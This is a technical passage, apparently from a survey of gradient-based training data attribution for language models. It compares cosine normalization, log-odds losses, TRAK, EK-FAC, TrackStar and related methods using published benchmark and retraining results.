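Yu and colleagues found much smaller gains when they fine-tuned a model on invented facts, each stated in up to 50 documents. The facts were either constant functions or rules for sorting objects. The table gives the average share of the correct documents that each score found, with ordinary cross-entropy as the loss for the training documents. The checkpoint scores correspond to TracInCP and GAS.

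| Task | Dot product, final model | Cosine, final model | Dot product, eight checkpoints | Cosine, eight checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A random ranking would score 0.01 to 0.02. Normalization helped when the data contained distractors and otherwise made little difference, and even ranking by the best cosine score missed more than 70% of the correct documents. EK-FAC, which uses curvature but no normalization, did much better on the functions without distractors (0.59) and on the sorting rules (0.19). The size of a document's whole gradient was evidently not the main obstacle to finding the correct documents in these experiments.

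### The direction may reflect the format of the answer

Once normalization removes gradient length, a ranking depends on what the direction represents. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether two gradients point the same way because the examples involve the same task or because their answers have the same format. Task and format usually go together in benchmarks, so the researchers varied them separately.

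They took questions from five benchmarks covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting a program's output. They rewrote each set of questions in seven answer formats, producing 35 datasets: two formats were true-or-false, four were multiple-choice and one was JSON. For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the answer's loss. They then averaged the cosines between the gradients for all pairs of examples from two datasets.

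Noisy gradients lower this average even when two datasets have the same underlying gradient direction. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average by √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the average cosines between gradients of different examples within each dataset.

Gradients from different tasks with the same kind of answer had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, while gradients from the same task with different kinds of answers had a cosine of about 0. The pattern held throughout pretraining and in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The gradients excluded the layers that convert between tokens and vectors, so the result isn't just an effect of shared answer tokens in those layers.

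Kim and colleagues also examined data that Xia and colleagues had selected with LESS, a method that uses cosine similarity to choose training examples for a target benchmark. The selection for each of three benchmarks was 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. In the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, multiple-choice answers were 3.7 times as common as in the whole pool. For BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, and for TydiQA, a question-answering benchmark, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

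Despite the first ratio, examples with multiple-choice answers made up only about 3% of the selection for MMLU, because they were just 0.9% of the pool. The drop in long answers was much larger, from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection.

This is strong evidence against treating a high cosine as proof that two examples require the same skill. It is less informative about tracing individual facts, because at least 63 of every 64 pairs in the averages involved different questions, so the experiment can't show whether two statements of the same fact have similar gradients. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that training on data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, so a preference for format may help when selecting data.

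### What the length was good for

Some analyses need the gradient's length. Self-influence, for example, can't identify mislabeled data once both gradients are normalized, because an example's cosine similarity with itself is always 1. Pruthi and colleagues' success at finding mislabeled data depended entirely on gradient length.

Normalization also hides how much an example changed the model. In the earlier one-parameter model, all training gradients point the same way, so every example has a cosine of 1 with the test example. An example that the model already predicted almost perfectly gets this score too, even though training on it changed almost nothing. The high score may be appropriate for finding everything that supports a prediction, but it is wrong for finding what changed the model.

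GAS treats checkpoints similarly. When the one-parameter model's margin is 0, TracInCP multiplies a training residual of 0.5 by a test residual of 0.5 and adds 0.25 times the step size. At a margin of 9.21, it adds only 10⁻⁸ times the step size. GAS adds the full step size both times, even though there is almost nothing left to learn at the second checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider this an advantage because large test gradients tend to occur before the features responsible for the final prediction have become dominant. That is a reasonable argument for explaining the final prediction, but weighting the checkpoints equally means that GAS no longer estimates how much the loss fell during training.

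Normalization also enlarges the rounding errors described earlier. Random errors do limited harm because a gradient that is mostly random noise gets a low score. Two random directions in the 65,536 dimensions that TrackStar uses typically have a cosine of about 0.004. Errors that share a direction, as may happen after softmax collapse, are more harmful.

One precaution is to divide by ‖g‖ + c, where c is much larger than the expected rounding error but much smaller than an ordinary gradient. Ordinary gradients would then have a length close to 1, while pure rounding error would stay close to 0. But genuine gradients much shorter than c would again receive low scores.

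### Surprising tokens still dominate a document

Normalizing a document's gradient doesn't change its direction, and a few surprising tokens can largely determine that direction. The earlier 21-token passage has one token with a confidence factor of 0.7 and twenty with 0.001. Suppose the tokens' gradients are perpendicular to each other and differ in length only because of this factor. If the test gradient has the same direction as one of the confident tokens' gradients, its cosine with the passage's gradient is 0.0014. Dividing each token's gradient by its own length before adding them would raise the cosine to 1/√21, or 0.22, about 150 times as high.

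This may explain why Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's highest-ranked documents for a fact were less likely to state it when the fact was among the most common than when it was moderately common. They suspect, among other causes, that the model learned the most common facts early, leaving small gradients at the end of training. TrackStar normalizes each document's gradient as a whole, which can't help if the tokens that state the fact have much smaller gradients than the rest of the document.

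Liu and Yang do adjust the weight of individual tokens. Their heuristically adjusted influence functions (HAIF) divide each token's gradient by that gradient's length, add up the results, divide the sum by its length and take the dot product with the test gradient. They tested the method by training models on biographies of invented people and then asking for each person's date of birth, email address, phone number or postal address. A method succeeded if it ranked that person's biography first. The table shows the success rate for questions that the model answered correctly.

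| Model | Dot product | Cosine | Relative influence | HAIF, token step only | Full HAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.6% | 12.2% | 21.9% | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion | 0.0% | 2.5% | 49.3% | 66.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 1.5% | 2.8% | Not available | 68.1% | 78.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the token step. The test also has a sound basis, because Liu and Yang retrained without individual texts and found that the person's biography was the most influential one for every correct answer they checked. In a harder version, the model had to infer a birthday from the name of a festival or an address from a nearby landmark. HAIF again did best, but retraining showed that the expected text was the most influential only 13% of the time, so ranking that text first is little evidence that a method measures influence.

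Another of their experiments shows the imbalance between tokens more directly. They trained a model on 100 texts of 256 tokens each, then tried to trace passages from these texts to their sources. Cosine similarity, relative influence and HAIF all did about equally well when a passage began at the start of its text, but every method except HAIF became less accurate when it began later. The largest gradients were mostly at the first few tokens, so the other methods had been matching the openings of the texts.

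Liu and Yang's theoretical case is weaker. They argue that influence functions are unreliable for tokens with large gradients, and show that errors in a logistic regression model grow in proportion to gradient length. But an estimate that is always off by the same percentage would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that large gradients receive too much weight. They offer better evidence by reporting cases in which a text had large token gradients but retraining without it barely changed the parameters.

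Giving every token equal weight also causes problems. A comma counts as much as the word that states a fact, and so does a token whose gradient is mostly rounding error. The division removes the confidence factor, but it also removes differences in gradient length that come from the Jacobian.

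## Measuring log-odds instead of loss

Replacing cross-entropy with the log-odds loss (the negative logit margin) removes the confidence factor but keeps the other differences in gradient length. An attribution tool can compute its gradients from this loss even if the model was trained with cross-entropy.

### Two losses with the same direction

Cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the logit margin. Its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m), which is the same as −(1 − p). The log-odds loss is −m, so its slope is −1 at every margin. The parameters affect both losses only through m, so the chain rule gives

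∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(log-odds loss).

At the logits, the log-odds gradient is −1 for the target and pᵢ/(1 − p) for each wrong token i. The wrong-token entries are shares of the remaining probability, so they add up to 1. The gradient's length stays between 1 and √2 however confident the model is. This would make log-odds a poor training loss, because it has no minimum and would push up the margin as hard for tokens the model already predicts correctly as for tokens it gets wrong.

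For a single token, unit normalization cancels the factor 1 − p, so the two losses give identical results. A document is different because its gradient is a sum. If vₖ is the log-odds gradient of token k, then

cross-entropy: Σₖ (1 − pₖ)·vₖ

log-odds: Σₖ vₖ

and the weights inside the first sum change its direction. Take the earlier passage with one surprising token and twenty confident ones, and suppose again that the vₖ are perpendicular and equally long. Under cross-entropy, the surprising token's gradient is about 157 times as long as the sum of the other twenty. Under log-odds, the sum of the twenty is 4.5 times as long as the surprising token's gradient. Normalizing the document's gradient afterward doesn't change either ratio.

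The result resembles HAIF's token step, except that log-odds keeps the length differences that come from the Jacobian. Both give more weight to predictable tokens that carry little information.

### Computing the margin safely

Code that computes p first and then log(p/(1 − p)) fails for the most confidently predicted tokens, because in fp32 p rounds to 1 at a margin of about 16.6 and the formula divides by zero. Computing the margin m directly from the logits avoids this. The code copies the logits, sets the target's entry in the copy to minus infinity, and subtracts the log-sum-exp of the copy from the target's original logit. Automatic differentiation of −m then returns −1 for the target and a softmax over the remaining tokens. For the earlier logits [9, −9, −9], this gradient is [−1, 0.5, 0.5]. If the confidence factor is also needed, 1/(1 + e^m) gives it without subtracting p from 1.

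### TRAK treats a network as logistic regression

Park and colleagues used log-odds in TRAK for a different reason. They wanted to apply the one-step Newton formula, which works well for logistic regression, to neural networks.

They start by approximating the margin as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values θ*:

m(θ) ≈ m(θ*) + ∇m · (θ − θ*).

Cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−m), so with this approximation training has the form of a logistic regression. The weights are the network's parameters, the input for each example is its gradient ∇m, and every label is positive. This works for any number of classes because the margin compares the correct class to all the others combined.

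A gradient with millions of entries is too long to use as an input, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a shorter vector φ. The score of training example i is then

(1 − pᵢ) · φ′ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ,

where φ′ belongs to the test example and the rows of Φ are the vectors of all training examples. Park and colleagues write the factors 1 − pᵢ as a diagonal matrix Q. This matrix restores the confidence factor that the log-odds gradient lacks, because the model was trained with cross-entropy and each example pulled on the parameters in proportion to 1 − pᵢ.

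They also average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to handle duplicates better, since some of the models will have seen fewer copies. Finally, they set the smallest scores to zero.

The score leaves out two parts of the Newton formula, the correction for leverage and the weights pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) in the curvature. Park and colleagues found that neither made much difference to their estimates. But the missing weights can matter a great deal for confident examples, because they cancel the confidence factor. In the model with ten identical examples and one weight, TRAK's formula gives each copy a score of 0.0005, while retraining without one copy lowers the weight by 0.089. Without Q, the score is 0.1, which is nearly right. Q would only rescale the scores if all examples were equally confident, but it distorts the ranking when the training set mixes confident and uncertain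 examples.

### What the theory of TRAK says

Tong and colleagues analyze how much error each of TRAK's approximations adds. They compare two extreme cases, a test example identical to the training example and a test example unrelated to it.

In both cases, the error from treating the margin as linear is of the same order as the influence TRAK estimates. The error from the Newton step is smaller by a factor of roughly √n for n training examples. So TRAK can't be relied on to rank examples exactly, but it can still separate strong influences from weak ones, because an identical example has a much larger influence.

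Random projection can destroy this advantage. Projecting d parameters down to k numbers multiplies the score of an identical example by about k/d, but that of an unrelated example by only about √(k/d), so the two get closer as k falls. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile score among identical examples by the 95th percentile score among unrelated ones. The result was 1.66 for the true influence and 1.49 after the linear approximation. It fell to 1.11 with a projection to 100 dimensions, 0.89 with 50, and 0.42 with 20, where many unrelated examples outranked identical ones.

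The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks trained on small datasets. They also use the full Newton formula, including the curvature weights that TRAK leaves out in practice, so they don't show whether Q helps or hurts. Finally, they assume the loss has a minimum amount of curvature. For cross-entropy the curvature is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the prediction nears certainty, so the guarantees are presumably weakest for confident examples.

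A rough separation of strong from weak influences may be enough for choosing data in bulk. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) used an adapted version of TRAK to select pretraining text for four target tasks. On all four, small language models trained on the selected text did better than models trained on random text.

### A benchmark of invented facts

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the confidence factor. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, the source of the invented facts mentioned earlier, uses Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the model learns 50 functions, each of which has a newly created name and always returns the same newly created token. Because the names and tokens are new, the model could only have learned the answers from the fine-tuning documents.

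The documents explain the functions in the style of tutorials, test files or cheat sheets. The test question has the form "The output of f(67) is", which none of these documents contain. Each distractor is a single line in that form about a different function that returns the same token. A second task uses rules for sorting objects into two queues, for example by whether a suitcase has a red strap.

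Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. For each question they measured recall, the share of the N correct documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked ones. Over this range, recall on the function task fell from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. They attribute this to redundancy. But every model was trained for about 1,000 steps, so it was trained on each document 200 times when N was 1 and only four times when N was 50, and the effect of redundancy can't be separated from that of fewer repetitions. Part of TRAK's decline came from its projection. With 126,976 dimensions instead of 4,000, its recall at N = 50 was 0.51, as the theory predicts.

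#### Changing the loss and selecting tokens

They then replaced cross-entropy with log-odds for the training documents, scored each position in a document separately, and averaged only the ten highest scores. Positions can be scored separately because a layer's gradient is a sum of terms, one for each position in the text. The terms don't correspond perfectly to single predictions, since the loss on a later token also contributes to the terms for earlier positions.

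For one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, a plain dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01 with cross-entropy over all tokens. Selecting the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The table shows averages over different values of N and over repeated training runs.

| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
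|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | Dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

On the function task without distractors, switching from loss to log-odds accounted for nearly all of the improvement. With distractors, log-odds alone did badly because averaging again favored the short distractors. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, recall was 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC. Selecting the top ten tokens therefore seems to help with distractors largely because it makes document length irrelevant. On the sorting rules, log-odds and token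 selection both helped, but recall stayed low.

The tokens behind the scores changed as the identity predicts. On the function task without distractors, the answer token took up 0.2 to 1.3 times its normal share of the ten highest-scoring positions under cross-entropy, and 5 to 11 times under log-odds. In one document about a sorting rule, the highest scores moved from the names of objects to the words for the outcome, and the document rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

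The clearest evidence against the confidence factor comes from TRAK's matrix Q. The model had memorized the correct documents, so their average 1 − p was 0.007 to 0.009. For the distractors it was 0.17 to 0.20, probably because nothing in the text predicts the function's name or the random input. Multiplying by Q thus favored every distractor by a factor of about 20 or more, and TRAK ranked a distractor first for every question. With the wide projection, average recall was 0.00 with Q and 0.40 without it. Yu and colleagues also multiplied the other methods' log-odds scores by Q, and with distractors each method's recall fell to 0.02 or less.

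#### Limits of the benchmark

The test question's gradient always came from log-odds, even in the comparisons labeled cross-entropy. If the answer is one token and the scores come from a single finished model, using log-odds multiplies all scores for a question by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. But TracIn adds up scores over checkpoints, and log-odds gives late checkpoints more weight than cross-entropy would, so its "cross-entropy" results don't quite describe the original method.

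Fine-tuning also damaged the models. In the three that Yu and colleagues checked, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. The confidence factor should do the most harm in models that have memorized their training documents this thoroughly, so the gains may be smaller in other models. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, had a recall of at least 0.96 on every task. High recall in this benchmark shows that a method finds the text that states a fact, which is easier than showing that the model depended on that text.

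### Removing the documents and retraining

To test dependence directly, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, Akyürek and colleagues' collection of Wikipedia facts. They fine-tuned mT5-small (300 million parameters) on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it learned during fine-tuning. Each method ranked the entire training set for each fact. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the original model again with eight random seeds, and compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with the 86% average for models trained on all the data.

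The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing 11,522 examples, which is how many examples state at least one of the 50 facts. For TRAK, the standard score includes Q. For the other two methods, it uses cross-entropy.

| Method | Standard score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 | Not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 46 ± 3 |
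| Dot product | 7 ± 3 | 22 ± 3 | 23 ± 2 |

Every method found more damaging sets of examples when it used log-odds instead of loss, including when fewer examples were removed. Selecting tokens made little difference. The margins of error cover only the variation between retraining runs, not the choice of facts, and 50 facts is a small sample. Still, a rise from 8 to 40 points is too large to be explained by the choice of facts.

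Removing every example that states one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of those examples, lowered it by 15. The model evidently relied on much more than explicit statements. Removing the log-odds selections also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points. But removing the standard selections hurt those other facts too. For all three methods, switching to log-odds increased the accuracy drop on the 50 chosen facts by at least as large a proportion as the drop on the other facts, so it didn't simply trade precision for a larger effect.

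### Why TrackStar found no difference

Chang and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion while developing TrackStar. They computed gradients from the loss, the margin and the target's logit, and used each to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for ones that support the model's factual answers. Mean reciprocal rank was 0.295 for the loss, 0.293 for the margin and 0.288 for the logit, so they concluded that the choice has little effect and kept the loss.

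However, they multiplied each token's margin gradient by p − 1 to convert an effect on the margin into an effect on the loss. By the identity above, the product is the cross-entropy gradient, so the experiment compared cross-entropy with itself. The difference of 0.002 presumably reflects details of the calculation. The logit version uses a different gradient because it ignores the competing tokens, but it also keeps the confidence factor.

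Another result in the same appendix is closer to a real test and harder to reconcile with the findings of Yu and colleagues. For language models, TRAK multiplies a whole text's score by the text's average value of 1 − p instead of correcting each token. Chang and colleagues report that this average ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 and barely affected the results. Correcting per example therefore weights the tokens almost exactly as plain log-odds would. Dropping the factor within a text in this way ruined the ranking, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.001, compared with 0.122 when they corrected each token.

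Normalization doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's poor result partly to its unnormalized gradients, but on the function task, Yu and colleagues got a recall of 0.99 from log-odds with a plain dot product, which doesn't normalize gradients either. Log-odds also helped methods that do normalize. On the same task, switching from loss to log-odds raised the recall of cosine similarity from 0.08 to 0.99, and that of Yu and colleagues' version of TrackStar from 0.14 to 0.91 before any selection of tokens.

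The measure of success doesn't explain the collapse to 0.001 either. The collapse was in retrieval, where mean reciprocal rank and recall both score how well a method finds texts that state the fact. Keeping the confidence factor does help on the other measure Chang and colleagues used, the effect of one more training step, because a step on a confidently predicted text hardly changes the model.

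The number of candidates probably matters. With only 300 distractors per question, Chang and colleagues' TRAK implementation had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, so its scores contained some useful information that was lost when the candidates were millions of sentences. The benchmark of invented facts has at most a few thousand candidates in the main experiments.

The difference between pretraining and fine-tuning may matter even more. In the memorized documents, the model predicts the token that states the fact about as confidently as the tokens around it, so that token's cross-entropy gradient is small. The sentences in the TrackStar test had an average target probability of at most 0.4. In text like that, the most confidently predicted tokens are likely to be word endings and stock phrases, while the model is still unsure about names and facts. The confidence factor would then reduce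 the influence of uninformative tokens, and removing it would restore that influence.

This account fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it. The obvious test would be to use log-odds for every token of a pretrained model's training text, without multiplying by 1 − p afterward, and to normalize each document's gradient as TrackStar does.

### Is it still influence?

Cross-entropy training scales each token's log-odds gradient by a confidence factor, 1 − p. If 1 − p is 0.001 for a token, the next training step on it moves the parameters a thousandth as far as the log-odds gradient suggests. On this view, an influence score should include the confidence factor, because a score without it describes a model trained differently from the actual one.

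The objection is strongest for the modified version of EK-FAC. Yu and colleagues took its gradients from log-odds but kept the curvature of cross-entropy, arguing that the curvature should describe the loss the model was trained on. That curvature is already small for confident examples, which offsets their small gradients. In the model with one weight and ten copies, combining the log-odds gradient with the cross-entropy curvature gives each copy a score of 16. The ordinary influence function gives 0.084, and the true change is 0.089.

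The reply is that influence scores are supposed to predict the effect of removing data, and removing the sets of examples chosen using log-odds did more damage. TRAK also has a theoretical defense, because its simplified formula has no curvature weights to cancel the confidence factor. Dropping Q can therefore bring it closer to the full Newton formula, as it does for the ten copies. For EK-FAC, the only support is the evidence from retraining.

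That evidence is about rankings. A score can be 180 times too large and still put the right examples at the top if the scores of competing examples are too large by a similar factor. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether log-odds scores predict the size of a change, for instance by adding up the scores of random subsets as Park and colleagues did. They also removed thousands of examples at once, and a score that overstates the effect of removing one redundant example may still be a good guide to the effect of removing the whole group. The retraining results therefore don't show that log-odds is better for estimating the effect of a single document.

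### A case for keeping the factor

The method in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* includes a confidence weight on purpose, though for the test examples instead of the training data. The aim is to find sentences that help a model prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one that is nearly identical. The margin M is now the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other. The loss is log(1 + e^−M), and its gradient is

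−1/(1 + e^M) · ∇M.

The weight in front has the same form as 1 − p, so a pair on which the model already has a strong, correct preference contributes little. The argument is that changes in the training data are unlikely to affect such a preference but could easily reverse a weak one.

The weight would not change the ranking for a single test pair. But the study averages the loss over several hundred pairs for each of 15 grammatical phenomena, and the weight determines which pairs dominate that average. With log-odds, pairs that the model would get right almost regardless of its training data would count as much as pairs it is unsure about.

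To check the rankings, the researchers removed 60,000 sentences per phenomenon, about 2.5% of the training data, and trained models with 67 million parameters from scratch. They excluded sentences that directly contained the phenomenon. Accuracy fell further than when they removed similar random sentences, for all 15 phenomena and in all five of the models they started from. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

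This shows that the weighted score finds sentences that matter, but *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports no comparison with an unweighted score in its main experiments, so the score might work as well without the weight. The drops were largest for phenomena the models had learned poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between original accuracy and extra drop. This could be because confident preferences are hard to disturb, or because the weight favored evidence for weak preferences and missed the evidence for strong ones.

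## Facts learned before the period examined

Gradient methods often examine only part of a model's training, such as a few checkpoints from fine-tuning. If the model already predicted a fact with near certainty at the first of these checkpoints, its gradient on that fact is close to zero at all of them. The methods' scores then contain almost no information about where the fact came from. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation.

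A fact that the model learns partway through the examined period causes less trouble. Its gradient is also tiny by the end, but it was large at the earlier checkpoints, and a method that sums over checkpoints, such as TracIn, can use those larger gradients.

Suppose that pretraining raises the logit margin in the earlier one-parameter model from 0 to 9.21, and that someone examines only the fine-tuning that follows. About 25 million fine-tuning checkpoints would together add as much to the example's TracIn score as one checkpoint from the start of pretraining.

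The near-zero scores are correct for the fine-tuning documents, which didn't teach the model the fact, but it would be wrong to conclude that no document taught it. Unit normalization can hide the problem because the scores no longer look small.

### Old facts and new facts

Akyürek and colleagues studied this problem in mT5-base, a 580-million-parameter language model already pretrained on all of Wikipedia. The correct answer was among its top three predictions for 24.3% of the test facts. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences raised this to 47.4%.

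To avoid saturation, they based their main results on facts that the model learned during fine-tuning. For these facts, the correct answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but was its top prediction afterward. They calculated normalized TracIn scores from three pretraining checkpoints and, separately, from three fine-tuning checkpoints. In an appendix, they did the same for facts the model had learned during pretraining. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on a scale of 0 to 100.

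| When the model learned the facts | TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During fine-tuning | 62.4 ± 2.0 | 48.6 ± 4.4 | 77.6 ± 1.5 |
| During pretraining | 54.5 ± 2.0 | 64.2 ± 2.6 | 77.6 ± 3.2 |

BM25, the keyword search, did best in both rows without using the model. For TracIn, each group of facts in both rows was hardest to trace with checkpoints from the period in which the model learned it. If saturation were TracIn's main obstacle, those checkpoints should have worked best.

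Saturation could still explain the first row. The model hadn't yet learned these facts at the pretraining checkpoints, so its gradients on them were large. The fine-tuning checkpoints came after 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and by then it may have learned many of them. But this reasoning fails for the second row. Those facts should have had small gradients throughout fine-tuning, yet TracIn did better with the fine-tuning checkpoints.

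Akyürek and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups of facts, partly because the facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many supporting sentences. This difference affects comparisons between rows but not between the two TracIn columns, which cover the same facts.

Normalization may be part of the explanation, since a small gradient can still point in a useful direction. The model can also be correct without being confident, and if it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the gradient is far from zero. Technical choices mattered a great deal too. Including the end-of-answer token lowered the score with pretraining checkpoints by 24.8 points, nearly twice the gap between the TracIn columns in the first row.

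### Invented facts

Akyürek and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 50,000 invented facts about numbered entities, such as where "entity-3300" was written. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 81%. On facts learned this way, TracIn reached a mean reciprocal rank of 100, compared with 87.7 for BM25.

This shows that TracIn can work very well when the model starts with no knowledge of the facts. It is weaker evidence that saturation caused the poor results on real facts, because the invented set differs in other ways. Each entity has four spellings, including "4-entity" and "entity-IV", which makes keyword search harder. Pretraining contained no similar sentences that could also account for the model's predictions. Finding a correct sentence was also easier, since a baseline that favors every sentence with the right answer scored 36.5 on the invented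 facts and 14.5 on the real ones.

Akyürek and colleagues' results for a method that compares hidden representations are the best reason to doubt that saturation explains why invented facts were easier to trace than real ones. The method uses no gradients, so saturation can't shrink its scores, yet its performance rose from 64.3 on the real facts to 99.6 on the invented ones. Something other than saturation must have made the invented facts much easier to trace.

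When a test is run can matter as much as when the gradients are taken. When Chang and colleagues searched all of C4, BM25 found texts that state a fact far more reliably than TrackStar, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 compared with 0.338. But one more training step on TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. They take this as evidence that the texts that state a fact are often not the ones that influence the model most. However, the extra step comes after pretraining, so it measures what a text can still teach the model, which may be little if the text taught it the fact early on.

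### Catching the gradient while it is large

One remedy is to choose checkpoints by loss. Akyürek and colleagues spaced theirs evenly in inverse perplexity (e^−loss) instead of in training steps, which places more checkpoints where the loss is falling quickly. An example that the model learns early gets a useful score only if a checkpoint comes before the model has learned it. The average loss is an imperfect guide to when the model learns a given example, because the losses on individual tokens drop at different times and often within a short window. This remedy also requires developers to have saved and shared checkpoints from early in training.

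Another approach records each example's gradient when the model trains on it. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) does this during the normal backward pass. For a linear layer, an example's gradient is the sum, over its tokens, of the product of two vectors that training already computes, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Traceprop multiplies each vector by a small random matrix and stores the sum of the products of the resulting vectors. It also collects statistics on the two original vectors to approximate the curvature. This added 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

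If the model learns an example early, Traceprop stores the large gradient from that step, and later training doesn't shrink the stored copy. But Traceprop has to be running at the time. Nautiyal used it on fine-tuning runs that train small adapters, so these recordings don't include gradients from pretraining. There is also no evidence yet that early gradients improve the scores. In a single comparison, the recorded gradients did about as well as gradients from the final checkpoint.

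Nautiyal also tried to trace the predictions of a 160-million-parameter model after fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, which it could partly do already. When Nautiyal retrained the model on random subsets of the data, no method's predictions correlated with the results above about 0.07. Nautiyal suggests that the model relied on what it already knew and barely depended on any single fine-tuning example. This is plausible, but the retraining results were so noisy that the estimated maximum correlation for any method was only 0.17 ± 0.32.

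### Giving credit at every step

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, calculate an example's contribution during training. They start from the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's total payoff among its members. Each member receives the average amount it adds to the payoff by joining, taken over all possible subsets of the other members.

Calculating each example's Shapley value for a whole training run would require retraining the model an enormous number of times. Wang and colleagues instead treat each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and the payoff is the reduction in validation loss from that step. If the loss changes linearly over such a small step, each example's Shapley value is the step size times the dot product of its gradient with the validation gradient. Adding these values over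 all steps gives the idealized TracIn score. On GPT-2, the linear approximation was usually within 10% of the true change in loss at each step.

An example that the model learns early keeps its credit for reducing the loss, even if its gradient is almost zero afterward. If later training undoes the improvement, the example keeps its credit and the later steps get negative credit. Duplicates remain a problem because the first copy used in training can receive nearly all the credit.

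Wang and colleagues found that an example's contribution depends on the stage of training. Early on, general text contributed a relatively large share, whatever the validation text was about. Later, text related to the validation text contributed most. A score from the final model can't show this change.

The method needs the validation gradient at every step, so people have to choose which facts to trace before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) describes this as a key limitation. Nautiyal notes that replaying training from saved checkpoints would let people trace facts they chose later, but would remove much of the method's advantage. The original formula also assumes plain gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that it doesn't carry over directly to Adam.

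### Following a change to the end of training

Step-by-step credit doesn't show whether an early change survived. A technique called unrolled differentiation follows the change through the rest of training. Suppose that a batch of b examples at step k includes the example of interest. Leaving it out would shift the parameters by (η/b)·gₖ, where η is the step size and gₖ is the example's gradient at that step. Each later step t multiplies this shift by about I − ηHₜ, where Hₜ is the curvature of that batch's loss. If training ends after T steps, the estimated rise in the final test loss is

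(η/b) · g′ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{k+1}) gₖ,

where g′ is the test gradient of the final model. The example's gradient comes from the step that used it, so a large early gradient still counts in full. In a direction with high curvature, the product shrinks toward zero because later training corrects the change. In a direction with low curvature, the change survives.

The exact calculation needs the model's state at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid this with a method called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and averages the gradients and curvature within each. They typically use six checkpoints and three segments. Over a segment of K steps with learning rate η, a parameter change along a direction with curvature σ is multiplied by e^(−ηKσ). If ηKσ is 5, less than 1% of the change survives,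 and if it is 0.01, 99% does.

Within a segment, the formula behaves much like an influence function with a damping of 1/(ηK), where η is the step size and K is the segment length. Confidently predicted examples add little curvature, so training on data the model already fits should leave most earlier changes intact. SOURCE can therefore attribute something the model learned in the first segment to an example whose gradient has long since vanished. But it may miss an example the model learns before the first checkpoint, because the example's average gradient over that segment would be small.

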